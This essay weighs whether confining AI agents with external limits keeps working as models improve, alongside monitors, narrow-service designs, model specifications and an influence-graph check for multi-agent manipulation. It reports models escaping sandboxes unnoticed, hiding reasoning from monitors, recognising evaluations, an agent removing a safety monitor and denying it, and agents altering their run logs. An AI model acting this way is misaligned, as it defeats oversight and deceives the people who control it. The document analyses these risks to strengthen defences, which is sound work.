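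Some people supervise agents without approving each step. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Supervising this way takes fewer clicks, but the user has to know enough to recognise a mistake and has to keep watching, which would be hard with 50 agents at once.

Policies most clearly save people work when a job is narrow and repeats, such as the online shop's refunds, where staff see only unclear cases and partial refunds. Each policy helps less with a general assistant because its tasks keep changing, and its user may have to approve a new exception for each task.

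## Whether minimising discretion scales as models improve

A general assistant that already needs a stream of exceptions will need more of them as its users give it harder jobs. A more skilled model could do those jobs, but it would also be better at finding ways round the remaining limits. The case for expecting least capability design to keep working rests on four premises:

1. Limits enforced outside the model hold however skilled the model is.
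2. Designers can split most valuable work so that the risky choices stay outside the model.
3. The cost stays bearable.
4. People can write the limits correctly.

If all four are true, a designer can install each new model without giving it more discretion than the last one had. But any one of them can be false while the others are true. For example, a company might abandon limits that work well because its competitors earn more without them.

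### Limits that don't depend on skill

The first premise is easy to justify for a model with few possible outputs. Let Y be the set of outputs that the orchestrator accepts, and let H(y) be the harm that follows if it acts on output y. The worst result the model can cause is

max H(y), taken over every y in Y

The model's skill doesn't appear in this expression. The rent payer's model can output only "yes" or "no". A far better model might choose differently between them, but it would have the same two options, with the same consequences. Noninterference, the guarantee that some label systems provide, also doesn't depend on the model's skill.

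The objection is that designers often can't calculate H or don't know everything in Y. If the output is an email to a person, Y contains every email anyone could write, and the harm depends on how the reader reacts. A more persuasive model can write a more harmful email than any the designer thought of. A flaw in the software that enforces the limit can also make Y larger than the designer intended. The OpenAI models that left a sealed test environment in July 2026 used a previously unknown flaw, and better models will presumably find more.

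Defenders can use the same skill to look for flaws first, but the stronger reply is that some limits leave very little to attack. A sandbox may depend on a whole operating system, whereas a program that accepts only "yes" or "no" can be a few lines long. A flaw in a computer can't leak a password that isn't stored on it. The first premise therefore seems close to true for short fixed answers and for things the designer has left out entirely. It is weaker for a large sandbox around a model that is good at breaking software, and weakest for free text that people act on.

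AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what the organisation did after its own agents misused their internet access. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and tightened internet access, but it also began monitoring tests as they ran rather than relying on limits alone. It had resumed most of its testing by October.

### Monitors that see less

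The usual alternative to limiting an agent's permissions is to have a second model watch the agent and step in if something looks wrong. This monitor may read the agent's tool calls, its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before acting) or both. Based on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

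A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take such a student about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had treated models' lack of such control as reassuring.

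AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped without raising an alarm in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The newest model in the tests, whose developer AISI didn't name, escaped without raising an alarm in 32% of its attempts, so the rate doesn't rise with every new model.

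This strengthens the case for outside limits. Unlike a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, a network block works even when the model doesn't write its reasoning down. It also works the same way during a test and after it. In one test, Mythos 5.2's reasoning included discussion of whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour at work.

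The sandbox results also support limits. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. A stricter sandbox leaves only complicated ways out, so it should make the monitor more effective as well as making escape harder. But the model did sometimes get out, which is evidence against relying on the sandbox without a monitor.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, objects that people can't contain what they can't see, and that their ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic's misconfigured test environments support this point, since they stayed open for months before anyone noticed. But limits can themselves provide some of the necessary evidence. For example, a network block can record every request it refuses, and that record is just as informative when the model has written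 no reasoning.

The record has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, and a monitor that the agent can switch off doesn't qualify as a reference monitor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter the records of their own runs.

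Monitors may not keep getting worse as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from OpenAI, found that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing the steps down, and concluded that scaling will make models harder to monitor through their reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a possible remedy, which is an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This helped in all three test models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. If it also works on leading models, designers could rely on monitors somewhat more, but a company choosing its limits today can't count on that.

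### Whether the work divides

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended something close to the second premise in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each deliver a bounded result with bounded time and resources. This was an alternative to the single agent pursuing long-term goals that many people expected highly advanced AI to be. One service would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could learn to do anything an agent could.

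A model with a narrow role need not be less skilful. A good translation model, for example, has to know a lot about the world, including law, cookery and jokes, but its job ends when it has produced the translated text. Least capability design depends on the same separation between what a model knows and what its output determines.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposing a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of confident assertions. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

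The guardrail resembles the model in the invoice example that can only narrow what the rules permit. But Bengio and colleagues seek safety by training a model that doesn't pursue goals, while least capability design puts limits around whatever model the designer has. Those limits would still be useful around a Scientist AI, because someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having software carry out the answers.

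The best-known argument against narrow roles is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. A tool AI only answers questions and leaves people to act. Gwern argues that tool AIs will lose to agents because agents are worth more, since they don't have to wait for a person, and become more intelligent, since they can choose what to read, which experiments to run and where to use their computing power. On this view, a system that can't make such choices will give worse answers, even when people only want answers.

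The second reason still holds. Coding agents improve their work by running a program, reading the error and trying again, and a model that had to write the whole program in one attempt would do much worse. But most of these choices don't matter for discretion. An agent can run a thousand experiments inside a sandbox and affect nothing outside it except through the program it hands over at the end, so least capability design has no reason to forbid the experiments. Gwern's argument is strong against removing all agency, but much weaker against withholding the steps that affect other people.

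It does apply fully when the agent has to learn from the outside world. An agent that sets a shop's prices learns what customers will pay by changing the prices, and a simulation may be a poor substitute. Code could limit its price changes to 5% a week, which would limit the loss but also slow the learning.

A related difficulty grows as models become more skilled. In chess, a person who overrules the best programs usually picks a worse move. If models become that much better than people at setting prices or choosing medical treatments, keeping the choice with a person will mean accepting worse choices. Limits partly solve this, because setting one needn't involve judging which choice is best. Someone who sets a maximum dose in a hospital's software needs to know which doses are almost never right, but doesn't need to be a better doctor than the model. Where even that is unclear, the second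 premise fails, and the designer has to choose between the model's skill and the safety of withholding the decision.

### What the limits cost a better model

Gwern's first reason is an objection to the third premise. If an unconfined agent earns more, the companies that use one will grow faster than those that don't, even if everyone would prefer the safer design. Claude Code users gave this view some support when they turned off permission prompts or wrote rules to avoid them.

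Whether limits are worth imposing depends on how often an unconfined agent would cause serious harm and how severe that harm would be. Suppose a company's agent is given 10,000 tasks a month, each worth £5. Confinement lowers its completion rate by seven percentage points, the same as CaMeL's loss with the o3 model, which costs the company £3,500 a month. Suppose also that the unconfined agent would cause a £50,000 accident once in every 100,000 tasks, and that confinement prevents all of these accidents.

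| | Monthly loss from accidents without confinement | Monthly cost of confinement | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | £5,000 | £3,500 | Confine it |
| A model with a tenth as many accidents | £500 | £3,500 | Don't confine it |
| The same better model, with access that makes each accident ten times as costly | £5,000 | £3,500 | Confine it |

The second row is the serious objection. A better model makes the same limits seem less worthwhile, and a company that reviews them every year will be tempted to remove them. The third row gives the reply, which is that companies give better models more access and, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) observes, the potential harm from an agent's mistakes grows with its access and with the stakes of the task. But the two effects may not cancel out. The calculation also omits harm to outsiders, which the company may never pay for. An agent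 that leaks customers' medical records may harm them far more than it harms the company.

The drawback of confinement may also shrink, because better planning models seem to lose fewer tasks to it. CaMeL, for example, lost fewer with o3 than with GPT-4o-mini. But a better model helps only with tasks it can plan beforehand, unlike those in AgentDyn. The third premise is therefore most plausible for routine work, and for work where a single accident would be so expensive that a company would confine even a very reliable model.

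### Rules and judgement

AI companies' own documents challenge the fourth premise more directly than the others. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic explains why it mostly tries to give the model good values and judgement and uses few strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and harder for a manipulative user to get round, but argues that they can't anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly.

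Anthropic is also concerned about how a model generalises from the rules it is trained on. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. The constitution still absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

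OpenAI reached a similar position in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, but OpenAI sets firm limits where it thinks people need protection.

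The schedule assistant shows why this is partly right. Suppose its rules allow it to send one email, to John, but John is on leave and his automatic reply asks people to write to his deputy. A sensible human assistant would send the schedule to the deputy. The rules block that, although the person who wrote them would have allowed it if they had thought of it. As models take on more varied work, they will meet more situations that nobody thought of.

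A stranger could also have written the automatic reply. If the model decides whether to believe it, an attacker can again try to deceive the model. The agent can instead ask the user, and if deputies come up often, the company can add a rule that allows mail to anyone the staff directory lists as John's deputy. People rarely set the right limits at the first attempt, so the fourth premise is more believable if it means that they can correct the limits before mistakes do serious damage. That version is harder to believe when the first mistake might be irreversible.

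Judgement is hard to specify too. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec.

### Judgement inside limits

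These documents describe how a model should behave when it has a choice. Least capability design determines which choices it has, so a developer can train a model for good judgement and still confine it. Banks train cashiers to recognise a customer who is being defrauded, and also limit how much a cashier can pay out without a second signature.

Neither company asks its models to exercise unlimited judgement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Model Spec as letting OpenAI set the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight,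 and notes that Claude isn't the only safeguard against misuse because Anthropic and the businesses that use the model have their own.

The two approaches also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Good judgement is most valuable in cases the limits don't cover, as with the shop's agent that could fix prices using only the permissions it needs. A model that accepts oversight is less likely to look for a way round a blocked action, which makes the first premise safer to assume. The limits, in turn, cap the damage when the training fails. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists "staying within bounds" among the ways a model can reduce the impact of its mistakes, and a sandbox can enforce some of those bounds on a model that doesn't keep to them itself.

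The new Model Spec has guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants, so a model may infer a request that the user never typed. A policy based only on the typed request would block the resulting action. Loosening the policy to accept inferences would be risky, because an attacker might have influenced the memories.

A limit can also stop a model from doing the right thing. A mail summariser that comes across an urgent fraud warning can't telephone the bank, however good its judgement. The designer could give it one narrow extra action, such as marking a message as urgent on the user's phone. A stranger could trigger a false alarm, but that would do little more than make the user glance at the phone.

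### Two agents that each obey the rules

Even if people write the right limits for every agent, those limits may not hold once agents work together. Drexler's collection of narrow services would contain many such combinations. Parisel proposes checking for them before the agents start work, using a map of which agents can affect which.

The method places everything an agent can read or write on a chart of the company. The distance between two actions a and b is

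d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth on the chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. With F at 1.75, two resources in the same team, at depth 3, are about 0.014 apart. Two in different teams of the finance department, at depth 2, are about 0.055 apart. If one is in finance and the other in engineering, which both belong to the operations division at depth 1, they are about 0.219 apart.

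In the **influence graph**, each agent is a point. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold:

- U can write something that V can read, or the two can message each other directly.
- The greatest distance between what U can write and what V can read is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. For agents that can message each other, all their actions count.

An agent's **effective autonomy** is everything it can do itself, plus everything that can be done by any agent it can reach along the arrows. If A(U) is the set of actions U has permission to take, then

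E(U) = A(U) ∪ A(V₁) ∪ A(V₂) ∪ …

where V₁, V₂ and so on are the agents that U can reach. This is a deliberately pessimistic measure, since being able to influence an agent isn't the same as being able to command it.

In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests the release of something restricted and another approves such requests. The company sets θ at about 0.219 and doesn't allow any two of an agent's actions, whether its own or those it can reach, to be more than 0.5 apart.

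| | Requesting agent | Approving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can write | A market-risk report, and evidence for the review | The decision |
| Can read | The decision, and the restricted release | The evidence, and a deployment policy in engineering |
| Greatest distance between its own actions | 0.055 | 0.219 |

Each agent is well within the limit of 0.5. The requester can't approve anything and the approver can't open the release. A careful company would divide the job between two people in the same way. But the approver reads evidence that the requester wrote. The distance from the requester's risk report to the approver's deployment policy is 0.219, which just reaches the threshold, so an arrow runs from the requester to the approver. The requester's effective autonomy therefore includes the decision on its own request. Its greatest distance is now 0.219, still within the limit.

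Suppose a stranger's text or a misunderstanding leads the requester to write misleading evidence. The approver judges the evidence as its rules require and approves the request, and the requester opens the release. No agent has exceeded its permissions. Parisel calls this decision manipulation, and the check reports it whenever one agent can influence another whose approval it needs.

The company could fix this by having the approver collect its evidence from a source the requester can't write to, which removes the arrow. It could also have a person make the decision, though approval fatigue makes that less reliable if there are many requests. Restricting the evidence to a few yes-or-no answers would reduce the requester's influence too, but the graph wouldn't show the improvement, because it shows only that a channel exists, not what the channel can carry.

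The threshold creates a more serious gap. If everything in the example belonged to one team, the distances would be about 0.014 and there would be no arrow, so the check would miss the same manipulation. A company can catch it by lowering θ to zero, but then someone must review an arrow for every pair of agents that shares anything. The distances also don't distinguish reading a file from deleting it, a limitation Parisel acknowledges. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many of its warnings would be useful in a real one.

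The amount of checking grows faster than the number of agents. Two agents have two possible arrows between them, and the company with 50 agents has 2,450. Software can compute them all, but people have to supply and update the chart, the sensitivity ratings and the list of which approvals unlock what. If the 50 agents share a chat channel and their permissions are varied enough for every arrow to count, each agent's effective autonomy is everything that any of them can do. Splitting the work among 50 narrow agents would then achieve very little by this measure, and the company would do better to replace the channel with code that passes each agent only the fields it needs.
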